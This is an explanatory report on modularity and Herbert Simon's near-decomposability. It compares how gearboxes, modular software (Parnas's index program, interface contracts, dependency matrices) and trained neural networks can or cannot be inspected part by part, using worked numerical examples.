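# Modularity and near-decomposability: what makes engineered artefacts inspectable, and whether neural networks share it

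## What it means to inspect a machine part by part

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything outside. Engineers design for it in machines and software, while biologists look for it in organisms and brains, and computer scientists in artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current image recognition and language models. Herbert Simon used a related term, near-decomposability, for systems whose parts interact weakly but not negligibly, so that an observer can study each part alone over short periods. Both ideas bear on whether a person can examine the parts of a complicated system and work out from them how the whole will behave.

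Inspection means examining a system's internals to predict or check its behaviour. Testing means supplying inputs and recording outputs, which requires no knowledge of the internals. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA lists inspection and test as separate methods of verification, and notes that testing produces data "at discrete points" for each requirement. NASA uses the word inspection more narrowly, mostly for looking at a finished product (for example, checking that a flag on a safety pin reads "Remove Before Flight"), but also for examining drawings and other records. It calls calculating what an assembled product will do from data on its lower-level parts analysis. Looking and calculating are hard to separate in neural networks, and inspection in the broad sense defined above includes both.

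A gearbox shows how inspecting a machine differs from testing it. Suppose a wheel with 80 teeth drives a small gear with 20, and a wheel with 75 teeth on the same shaft as the small gear drives another with 25. A tester who turns the input shaft at 100 revolutions per minute and reads 1,200 at the output has learned what happens at 100, and may reasonably guess what happens at 200. An inspector who opens the casing can count the teeth and multiply 80/20 by 75/25 to find that the output shaft turns 12 times as fast as the input at any speed the gears can withstand. The inspector can also measure every tooth against a drawing of the gear's intended dimensions. Gear Solutions' *The importance of gear inspection and the meaning of the data*, a trade article, describes two choices of reference, either a master gear in tight mesh with the gear under examination or the ideal gear, which is generally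 a mathematical description.

Testing is still necessary, because parts that each match their drawing can fail when they work together. NASA advises a final set of tests on as much of the complete system as practicable, to show that the elements are compatible where they meet.

### Three conditions

*Gearbox Reliability Collaborative Gearbox 1 Failure Analysis Report* (Errichello and Muller, 2012) describes the dismantling of a wind-turbine gearbox that had run for about three weeks before hot bearings and lost oil ended the trial. The inspection was meant to explain damage rather than certify a new machine, but it used the same kind of reasoning. On one large ring-shaped gear, Errichello and Muller found a patch of scuffing (surface damage from metal rubbing on metal) that recurred on every third tooth. The tooth counts of that gear and its partner share a factor of three, so a tooth damaged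 by trapped debris would keep meeting the same third of the teeth opposite. In another pair of gears, the counts share no factor, and the damage had reached every tooth. The tooth counts of individual gears thus explain a pattern that would look odd to someone who didn't know them.

Three things make it possible to inspect a machine part by part: the parts can be identified, each part behaves in the whole much as it does alone, and the inspector knows what each part is for. These conditions are a working breakdown, not an established taxonomy, but they can be applied to software and neural networks as well as to gears, and this report uses them throughout to compare the three.

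Identification is the easiest to overlook because it takes almost no effort in a gearbox, where you can see where a gear ends. Errichello and Muller could label each bearing with a letter and look up its maker and catalogue number. When they could not confirm a number on the bearing itself, they took it from the parts list on the assembly drawing.

If a part behaves in a machine much as it does alone, an inspector can take it out, measure it on a bench, and use the result in a calculation about the machine. A gear with 80 teeth, for example, has 80 teeth in either place. But this condition holds only approximately. Some properties belong to the assembly. The Gear Solutions article recommends putting backlash (the slack between meshing teeth) on the drawing of the gearbox instead of the drawing of the gear, which makes sense because the slack depends on how far apart the shafts are. Parts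 can also interact through things that nobody thinks of as connections. Errichello and Muller concluded that a shortage of lubricant had probably damaged a pair of gears, a toothed shaft coupling and a bearing in the same gearbox. Measuring any one of these parts on a bench would not have revealed that they shared an oil supply.

An inspector needs to know what a part is for to judge whether a measurement shows a defect. The same inspection found that someone had machined down the washers under a set of bolts. Their smaller size was a defect only because a washer is meant to spread the load of the bolt, and these no longer did, which increased the pressure on the iron housing. Someone who opened an unfamiliar machine might measure every gear perfectly and still not know whether a wheel with a single tooth was broken or designed that way, as in some mechanical counters. Engineers therefore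 keep records that link each part to the requirement it serves, a practice called requirements traceability.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give much the same reason for wanting modules in a trained network: an analyst could inspect each module's function and combine the results to understand the whole. Whether the three conditions hold for a trained network depends on what the network consists of.

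### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple repeated steps. Its basic element, the unit or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit receives 0.5 and 2, with weights 1 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.2 for that input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In convolutional networks, which process images, analysts usually treat a whole channel as the unit. A channel applies one small set of weights at every position in the image.

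A neural network's weights stay the same after training, like the shape of a gear, while its activations change with every input, like the gear's motion.

People choose the number of layers, the number of units and the pattern of connections. They do not choose the weights, which in a large model run to billions. Training finds them, by a procedure called gradient descent. The network starts with random weights and processes some examples, and a formula called the loss, *L*, scores how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed a little, and the procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

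*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Then it repeats, often millions of times. The rule contains no term for parts or for purposes. A weight ends up with its value because that value helped to reduce the loss in combination with all the others, and there is no drawing to hold it up against afterwards.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form suited to inspection. The model first breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. That vector starts off what they call the residual stream. The stream then passes a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, which here means ordinary units of the kind described above).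 Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, then, the stream is just a sum:

stream = original token vector + outputs of all earlier layers

At the end, a last step converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and independently add their results to the stream. Their basic function is to move information between tokens. A head reads from the stream at one position in the text and writes to it at another, so that a model processing "it" can use information from the noun some words earlier. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Each contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the end can use what a layer near the beginning wrote without the layers between taking part.

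The channel is also crowded. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and all the layers share the stream. Heads can share it by using different subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations. A direction may involve many of the stream's numbers at once. One head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap and avoid interfering with each other. The architecture does not assign subspaces to heads, so the assignment is also learned in training.

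A neural network's layers and heads are named, clearly bounded parts of its architecture, which its designers fixed before training began. Unlike a gear, a layer need not correspond to any one job that the trained network does. A job may begin in one layer and finish ten layers later, with the intermediate result carried in the residual stream. One layer may also hold thousands of units that contribute to hundreds of unrelated jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) makes the general point that recent models are modular in that they are composed of a few types of building block, but are not necessarily modular in what they do.

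### Modular in structure, modular in function

Researchers therefore distinguish two properties. The first, structural modularity, is judged from the connections or weights alone. For example, a network might have two groups of units, with every unit connected to all the others in its own group but only a few connections between the groups. For two equal groups of this kind, Béna and Goodman use a standard score, *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), where *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. *Q* is 0 when every unit connects to every other, is about 0.41 when a tenth of the possible connections between the groups exist, and approaches its maximum of one half as those connections disappear. An analyst can compute it without running the network.

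Functional modularity is modularity judged by what the parts do, usually by disabling them and observing which abilities disappear. A network that reads two handwritten digits side by side would be functionally modular if one group of units recognised the left digit, another recognised the right, and each could work without the other. Béna and Goodman, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, list four marks of a functional module: it performs a sub-function of a larger task, it responds only to certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to information outside itself. The last two come close to the condition that a part behave in the whole much as it does alone. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also requires that people be able to understand the sub-tasks. This matters for inspection because a group of units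 might be perfectly separable and still do something nobody can put into words.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, also count an approach as functional if it looks at activations and the information they carry, without disabling anything. They regard the relation between structural and functional modules as unclear, though they think the two should be correlated. The gearbox suggests one reason for caution, which is that a lot can depend on the links between two groups even when there are few of them. Its two stages meet at a single shaft, and all the power goes through it.

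The usual way to find out what depends on a part of a network is ablation, which means disabling the part and seeing what changes. For example, an analyst might set the output of one attention head to zero and check whether the model still closes the brackets it opens. Neuroscientists have long drawn inferences from brain injuries in the same way. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains that observing activity in a part during a task establishes only an association, whereas losing the ability along with the part indicates that the part was necessary. Ablating one part at a time can miss parts that duplicate each other. If two heads carry the same signal and either suffices, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear to be unused.

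A single ablation also leaves open the possibility that the affected task was simply harder and would have suffered from damage anywhere. In a double dissociation, removing part A impairs task A but not task B, and removing part B does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) recounts the textbook case from patients with brain lesions, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

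A double dissociation is good evidence that two parts differ in what they contribute but weaker evidence that either works alone, so researchers go too far when they read it as proof of two modules, as they often do. Suppose two tasks each draw on two groups of units, and a task succeeds if it has at least five points of support. Group A supplies six points to the first task and four to the second, while group B supplies four and six. Removing group A makes only the first task fail, and removing group B makes only the second fail. The dissociation is complete although both groups serve both tasks. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, a substantial older literature documents double dissociations in distributed systems, including neural networks, that have no separable components in the strong sense.

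All of these tests assume that the analyst has picked the right things to remove, and superposition puts that in doubt. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so features share units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. Its introductory example is a network that must store five features in two dimensions.

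Two dimensions can represent five features if the features' directions point outward from the centre of a circle at equal angles of 72 degrees. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, the two neighbouring directions give 0.31 each, and the two far ones give −0.81 each. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does, leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. The scheme can fail when features occur together. If two that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, their own readings fall to 0.19 and become zero after the same steps, while the direction between them, whose feature is absent, gives 0.31. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so they seldom occur together.

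Inspecting the network one unit at a time is difficult because its two units don't correspond to individual features. Each of the five features has its own direction, but setting either unit to zero would distort at least four of them.

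## Near-decomposability: when parts can be studied separately

Almost every part of a real system behaves somewhat differently in the whole than it does alone, because its neighbours influence it. In the early 1960s Herbert Simon studied when an observer can ignore these influences and still be nearly right. The best-known statement of his argument is a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, published as *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). In *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to the paper, Levin credits it with interweaving the notions of complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Simon argues for hierarchy and near-decomposability in different ways, so it helps to keep them apart.

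Simon defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to whatever level the observer chooses to treat as elementary. No subsystem has to be in charge of the others. For example, cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, and families make up villages. Simon identified the groups by how strongly their members interact, so a chart of who talks to whom would show a village as a dense cluster. In most physical and biological systems, grouping by location gives the same result, since strong interaction usually requires closeness. He noted that nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions because they allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. In an ordinary layer of a neural network, a unit's position has no meaning, because shuffling the units along with their weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

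### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

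Suppose the chance of a call while either man is adding a part is 0.01. Hora has 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies to complete, and he gets through any one of them without a call with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. Tempus has only one assembly to complete, but his chance of getting through it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, so he needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. An interruption also costs him more, about 100 parts' worth of work on average against about five for Hora. Simon multiplied the ratios:

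(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

Simon therefore estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch, but the ratio is nearer 2,000. His estimate counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The expected number of parts picked up to finish an assembly of *n* is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01, which gives about 1,170 for Hora's whole watch and 2.3 million for Tempus's. The corrected ratio is still easily large enough to support the argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously when he applied the parable to evolution. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on the number of stable intermediate forms. No watchmaker is necessary, because parts can come together at random as long as the stable combinations last.

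Another example in the paper, closer to inspection, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly should expect to try half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the expected number of tries falls to 10 × 50 = 500. The click lets them check each dial independently, so the work adds up across the dials instead of multiplying. An inspector who can check parts separately saves effort for the same reason.

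But the parable is about how a watch is built, and doesn't cover how the subassemblies affect each other once the watch is running. In a real watch they affect each other a great deal, and if one wheel jams, the hands stop. An inspector can study the parts separately only if they interact weakly while the system is working, which the parable doesn't establish.

### Fast inside, slow between

Simon introduced near-decomposability with the example of a gas. In a dilute gas, the forces between molecules are negligible, so a physicist can treat each molecule as independent, and the system is decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces begin to matter, but for a while the physicist can treat them as a small correction. Nearly decomposable systems lie in this middle range. Simon claimed that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and that in the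 long run it depends on them only in aggregate, through something like their averages.

Both claims rest on a theorem in Ando and Simon (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Take a set of quantities whose next values are fixed weighted sums of their present ones:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

If you list the members of each group together, the large coefficients *a*ᵢⱼ form square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some number ε. Ando and Simon showed that as the outside entries approach zero, the system behaves like a combination of two simpler systems. The first is a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, and accounts for short-run behaviour. The second has a single variable for each block and accounts for long-run behaviour.

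*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the two phases for tables of probabilities. For example, a tourist might move around one city all day and only rarely take the train to another. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the chance of going from place *i* to place *j* in an hour, and the *k*th power of the table gives the chances after *k* hours. After fairly few hours, the rows within each diagonal block become almost identical, so the tourist's likely location within the city hardly depends on the starting hotel. The rows for the two cities become almost identical to each other only much later, when the starting city hardly matters either.

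The theorem holds only if effects add up linearly, the coefficients stay fixed, and each group is tightly connected internally. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) reports that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the greatest degree of coupling between groups and on properties of the groups, including how much each one resists further division. A group made of two halves that barely interact would have a slow process of its own, so a single number could not represent it.

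The boundaries between subsystems depend on how small ε has to be. In Simon's chemical example, covalent bonds have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. If the threshold is just below the covalent bond energies, each molecule is a subsystem, but if it were below the hydrogen bond energy, molecules held together by hydrogen bonds would count as a single subsystem.

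Near-decomposability greatly reduces how much there is to describe. Among 1,000 parts there are 999,000 possible influences of one part on another. Suppose the parts are grouped like those of Hora's watch, into 111 assemblies of ten members each, and only the aggregate behaviour of an assembly matters outside it. Each assembly then has 90 influences to describe among its members, for a total of 9,990. Simon thought this was a large part of why people can understand complex systems.

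### Four rooms

His own illustration was the flow of heat in a building whose rooms have good insulation between them, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Four rooms are enough to show the effect and can be worked by hand. Rooms 1 and 2 share a thin wall, and so do rooms 3 and 4. Room 1 also faces room 3 through a thick wall, and room 2 faces room 4 in the same way. No heat leaves the building. Heat crosses each wall in proportion to the difference in temperature, with a coupling of 1 for thin walls and 0.01 for thick ones, so the temperature of room 1 changes at the rate

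d*T*₁/d*t* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₁)

and the other rooms follow the same rule with their own neighbours. Some patterns of temperature keep their shape as they fade, each at its own exponential rate. There are four of these, and any starting state is a mixture of them.

| Pattern | Decay rate, thick walls at 0.01 | Decay rate, all walls at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All rooms equal | 0 | 0 |
| Rooms 1 and 2 warmer than 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 2 |
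| Rooms 1 and 3 warmer than 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rooms 1 and 4 warmer than 2 and 3 | 2.02 | 4 |

With the thick walls in place, the difference between the pairs takes about 35 units of time to halve, while differences within a pair halve in about a third of a unit.

If rooms 1 and 2 start at 30 and 10 degrees, and rooms 3 and 4 at 12 and 8, the pairs average 20 and 10. By time 3, rooms 1 and 2 are at 19.73 and 19.68, so the difference between them has shrunk from 20 degrees to about 0.05. The gap between the pairs' averages has fallen only from 10 to 10 × e^(−0.06), or about 9.4. The example illustrates the short-run claim, since someone who studied the first pair as if the thick walls let no heat through would have predicted a difference of 0.050 degrees between its rooms, close to the true figure of 0.048.

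For the long run, call the averages *m*₁₂ and *m*₃₄. Adding the equations for rooms 1 and 2 cancels the flow between them and leaves

d*m*₁₂/d*t* = 0.01(*m*₃₄ − *m*₁₂)

The individual temperatures no longer appear. If rooms 1 and 2 had both started at 20 degrees, instead of 30 and 10, the average of the other pair would have followed the same course. The match is exact only because the two thick walls are equally thick. In a less symmetrical building, it would hold approximately once the rooms in each pair had reached nearly the same temperature, and from then on one thermometer per pair would be enough.

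If the thick walls also have a coupling of 1, then at time 3 the rooms of the first pair differ by 0.030 degrees and the averages of the two pairs differ by 0.025 degrees. The pairs no longer settle internally while they still differ from each other, so there is no time when one pair could be studied reliably on its own. The choice of pairs is also arbitrary now, because the four rooms form a ring with four equal walls, and rooms 1 and 3 could be treated as a pair just as reasonably as rooms 1 and 2.

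### Many weak links

The example has only one weak link per room. Suppose instead that the building has 501 pairs of rooms, and that ducts join each room to its partner with a coupling of 1 and to each of the 1,000 rooms outside its pair with a coupling of 0.01. Each outside link is still a hundred times weaker than the inside one, but together the outside links add up to 10. A difference within a pair now fades at a rate of 12, and the gap between a pair's average and the building's average fades at about 10. Because these rates are so close, the pairs no longer settle internally well before the building as a whole does, even though each outside link looks negligible on its own.

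The theorem still holds, because it concerns what happens as the outside entries shrink in a system of fixed size. The mistake is to apply the same small ε to systems of any size. The remedy is to add up the outside influences before judging whether they are weak. For the tourist, the relevant quantity is the total chance of leaving the city in an hour, whatever the destination. The normalised cut, a score for dividing a network's weights into groups, likewise uses the total weight that leaves each group. For a room's outside links in the larger building to total 0.01 again, each would have to be a thousand times weaker, at 0.00001.

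Influences are harder to add up when some can be negative, as in a neural network. A thousand influences of size 0.01 with independent random signs typically sum to about 0.3 in size, because most of them cancel. If they all have the same sign, they sum to 10. How far the signs agree depends on which units tend to be active together, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

A single part shared across a system can make the system harder to study in separate pieces, just as many weak links can. Simon encountered this problem when he described an economy as nearly decomposable. Most prices depend mainly on a few other prices and some broad averages, but household consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry, so he had to modify the idea to account for it. A transformer's residual stream is a similar shared part.

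### Small causes with large effects

The theorem also assumes linearity, and in a linear system a small disturbance has a proportionately small effect. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers calls the hope that complex systems are nearly decomposable "a little optimistic", because the connections cutting across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. He suggests thinking of such systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. *Simon on complexity*, a commentary on the 1996 edition of Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, makes a similar objection from chaos theory, arguing that if small initial differences can lead to large differences in outcome, it is doubtful that anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems. The 1996 edition discusses chaos, but the commentary finds no change in Simon's position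 on near-decomposability.

A thermostat can turn a small error in temperature into a wrong prediction about a furnace. Suppose a thermostat in the first pair of rooms starts a furnace when the pair's average falls below 19.8 degrees. An analyst who ignores the heat leaking through the thick walls predicts that the average will stay at 20 and the furnace will never start. In fact, the average passes 19.8 at about time 2. The predicted temperature is then off by only a fifth of a degree, but the prediction about the furnace is wrong. Chaotic systems are worse because they amplify errors at every step. An error of one part in a million that doubles at each step exceeds 1 after twenty steps.

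Linearity is not strictly necessary. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, showed that similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear equations, which describe prices, though one class is a narrow basis for generalising. Smooth nonlinear systems also respond almost linearly to small enough disturbances, and near a stable steady state the disturbances stay small. Neither argument covers the thermostat, which has a sharp threshold.

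Thresholds can also protect a part from its neighbours. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the ReLU removes the false readings that a single active feature produces. Digital circuits similarly treat a slightly wrong voltage as the right one. The objection from nonlinearity is therefore a good reason not to infer independence from weak links alone, but it doesn't show that weak links are usually amplified. Whether they are amplified varies by system, and often by input.

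### Whether the hierarchy is in the world

Simon himself raised the most awkward objection: people may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because they fail to notice or understand whatever is not. Observers of a complex system without hierarchy would have to follow more detailed interactions than they could remember or calculate, so they might hardly see it as a system at all. Simon also conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. He declined to settle the matter, but he thought that the watchmaker argument gave a reason to believe the hierarchy was real, and that this was "at least half the truth".

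Forty years later, Simon (2002) tried to strengthen that half. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* argues that under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others, which would make them common whether or not anyone observed them. Not all biologists have agreed that evolution favours this kind of structure. Conrad (1990) starts from two conflicting demands. An organism must have a reasonable chance of moving by genetic change from one well-adapted form to another, but disturbances must not upset it too easily. Conrad's answer is a structure with many redundant components and multiple weak interactions, but such interactions can add up and spoil a decomposition. An abstract in ISHPSSB (2001), the programme of a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, reports simulations in which selection tied apparently unrelated elements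 together across the whole organism, although it still describes the result as having features of near-decomposability. Simulated evolution of networks offers a more direct test of when modules appear.

The watchmaker argument is even weaker for trained neural networks. Tempus loses his work when interrupted because an unfinished watch falls apart, but gradient descent can resume from a network's saved weights, however interdependent they are. Stable subassemblies may still help for some other reason, but training can finish without them.

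Selective observation affects which systems people choose to study and which they believe they understand. It has much less effect on a test of a particular system, provided the observer predicts what a part will do on its own and then measures what it does in the whole. For example, someone convinced that the four rooms form two separate pairs would predict an average of 20 degrees for the first pair at time 3. The measured average would be 19.7 with the thick walls but about 15 with four thin walls, regardless of the observer's preference for hierarchies.

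## Interfaces: how designed modules allow local checking

Thick walls between the rooms of a house make the rooms affect each other only weakly. Software has no such walls, and in principle any line of a program can use data that another line has changed. Programmers limit how modules interact by agreeing on an interface, which declares the ways one module may affect another, and by making everything else in a module inaccessible to the others. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided one small program in two ways and showed that a program can have clear interfaces and still be badly divided.

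### One program, two designs

The program makes an index of titles. It takes each title and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also yields "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, which lets a reader find a title under any of its words.

In the flowchart design, each processing step is a module. Input reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each memory word, and records where each line starts. Circular Shift makes a table of the addresses where the shifted versions begin, Alphabetizing sorts the table, and Output prints the result. Master Control runs the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. But the modules communicate through tables in memory, so anyone writing Output has to know how Input packs characters and how Circular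 Shift lays out its addresses.

For the other design, Parnas started from a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and put each one inside a single module. The Line Storage module holds the text, and other modules can access it only by calling its functions. For example, CHAR(3, 2, 1) returns the first character of the second word of line 3, however the characters are packed. The Circular Shifter offers a similar function for shifted lines, and the Alphabetizer has one that returns the shifted line at a given position in alphabetical order. Input, Output and Master Control remain, but the programmer writing Output no longer needs to know whether the shifted lines are stored in memory or computed on request.

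Parnas called this criterion information hiding. Each module contains a design decision that the other modules do not rely on, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works inside. He compared the designs by asking which modules a programmer would have to rewrite after each of five changes.

| Change | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | Input | Input |
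| Not all lines kept in main memory | Every module | Line Storage |
| Characters packed differently | Every module | Line Storage |
| Shifted lines written out in full instead of indexed | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Alphabetizing spread out over time instead of done once | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

Parnas argues from one example, a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he chose the changes himself. His most important claim for inspection is that a reader can understand the flowchart design only as a whole but can study the other one module at a time. He described this as his subjective judgment. The table is better supported, because a module that never uses the packing format can't break when the format changes.

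Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface. He had specified the order in which the Circular Shifter lists its lines, although no other module needed that information. This ruled out an otherwise good design in which the shifted lines are produced in alphabetical order and the Alphabetizer does nothing.

Parnas pointed out that the two designs might share all their data formats and algorithms, and be identical once assembled into machine code. The boundaries between modules would then exist only in the source code and documents that people use to understand and change the program. He recommended blurring these boundaries in the machine code, because constant calls between small modules are slow, and a tool can avoid the delay by copying a function's instructions into the places that call it. Someone who had only the machine code might therefore be unable to find the modules, even if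 the program was carefully divided. A trained neural network presents a similar difficulty, since its weights come with no source code marking any module boundaries.

### Rules that every module obeys

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who study the economics of design, described the same practice for artefacts in general. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, they distinguish hidden modules, whose internal decisions don't affect other modules, from visible ones, which embody "design rules" that the designers of hidden modules must obey for the parts to work together. The shape and voltage of an electrical socket are design rules. A kettle maker has to follow them but can change the heating element without consulting anyone. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) say that engineers divide designs into modules to make complexity manageable,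 let people work in parallel and allow for an uncertain future. Only the first purpose directly concerns inspection, so a division that suits a company's teams may be less useful to an inspector.

In software, design rules usually take the form of interfaces or abstract classes, which specify the operations a part must offer but not how it performs them. *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) compared three students' programs for the same assignment, a system for writing and answering questionnaires. All three students defined an abstract class called Question for the features shared by all types of question. In two of the programs, the part that assembled a survey used only this abstract class, so a student could rewrite the multiple-choice questions without changing that part. The third student's equivalent part bypassed the abstract class and depended directly on every class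 of question and answer, which left only two classes in the program that could change independently.

### What a contract makes it possible to check

A contract makes an interface precise enough to check by pairing an assumption about what a module receives with a guarantee about what it does in return. Parnas's design includes part of a contract. It restricts how other modules may call Line Storage, and a call that violates these restrictions sends the program to an error-handling routine. For CHAR, the assumption might be that the caller requests only characters that exist, and the guarantee that CHAR returns the character last stored in that place. An inspector can then check Line Storage without reading Output. When checking Output, the inspector confirms that it requests only characters that exist and assumes that CHAR returns the right ones.

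Suppose a system has ten modules with ten possible states each, giving 10¹⁰ (ten billion) joint states. Checking each module separately takes about 100 checks, plus a comparison of each assumption with the guarantees it relies on. At a thousand checks a second, the local checks would take a tenth of a second, while checking every joint state would take nearly four months. The clicking dials of Simon's safe save work in the same way.

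The figure of 100 counts one check for each state of each module. If a module could receive any of five inputs in each state, the total would be 500, which is still small. But if a module's behaviour depended on the exact states of the other nine, checking that one module would take 10 × 10⁹ checks, as many as there are joint states. The saving comes from interfaces that expose only a small part of each module's internal state.

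Passing all the local checks doesn't automatically establish anything about the whole system. Imagine the ten modules in a line, each passing a number to the next. The contract for each one is that if the number it receives is between 0 and 100, the number it sends is too. It follows that the last module's output is between 0 and 100, provided that:

- each module keeps its contract in every state and for every permitted input, including those nobody happened to test;
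- the first module receives a number in the permitted range, and each later module's assumption covers everything its predecessor may send (if module 5 could accept only numbers up to 50, there would be a gap after module 4);
- the modules affect each other only through the numbers they pass, so that, for instance, module 2 can't overwrite module 7's memory.

The guarantees must also together imply the property that the inspector cares about. If each of ten modules is guaranteed to use at most 10 megabytes of memory, the system needs at most 100. On a machine with 64 megabytes, every module could pass its own check and the system could still run out of memory.

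Local checking needs more care when modules are connected in a loop. Suppose two modules each copy their input to their output, and each one's output is the other's input. Both satisfy the contract "if the input is at most 1, the output is at most 1". If the copying is instantaneous, both outputs could still be 5, because neither input meets the contract's assumption and so neither contract is broken. If each output instead depends only on the input one step earlier, and both outputs start at 1 or less, they stay within the limit because each step's outputs are bounded by the previous step's. A delay is not enough when the contracts guarantee that something will eventually happen. If each of two modules guarantees to send a message after it receives one, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

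### Counting dependencies

Engineers often start with a design structure matrix to see how far a real program allows this kind of separation. The matrix is a square table with the same list of files or modules down the side and across the top. A mark means that the item in that row depends on the item in that column. The table below shows a plausible set of dependencies in Parnas's information-hiding design. An indirect dependency passes through another module. For example, the Alphabetizer depends indirectly on Line Storage because it uses the Circular Shifter, which uses Line Storage.

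| | Line Storage | Input | Circular Shifter | Alphabetizer | Output | Master Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Line Storage** | self | | | | | |
| **Input** | direct | self | | | | |
| **Circular Shifter** | direct | | self | | | |
| **Alphabetizer** | indirect | | direct | self | | |
| **Output** | indirect | | direct | direct | self | |
| **Master Control** | indirect | direct | direct | direct | direct | self |

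Propagation cost is the share of cells that are filled once indirect dependencies are included. Here it is 18 out of 36, or 50%. If a programmer makes Line Storage call Output to print an error message, then Line Storage, the Circular Shifter, the Alphabetizer and Output form a loop in which each depends on all the others. This one extra call raises the number of filled cells to 27 and the propagation cost to 75%.

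The measure counts the routes along which a change could spread, not how far changes actually spread. In the table, every other module depends on Line Storage directly or indirectly, yet a programmer can change how Line Storage packs characters without changing any of them. The measure also depends on what counts as a dependency. If only function calls count, the flowchart design has four dependencies, from Master Control to the other modules, and a propagation cost of 9 out of 25, or 36%. It would then look like the better design, because the matrix would omit the shared tables that cause its problems.

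Mo and colleagues found further problems with propagation cost when they measured 108 open-source projects. Projects with more files tend to have lower scores. Of those with over 1,000 files, 70% scored below 20%, compared with about 48% of the smaller ones. They also found that an architecture can change drastically without much effect on the score. Propagation cost is therefore most informative for comparing versions of the same program, or programs of similar size.

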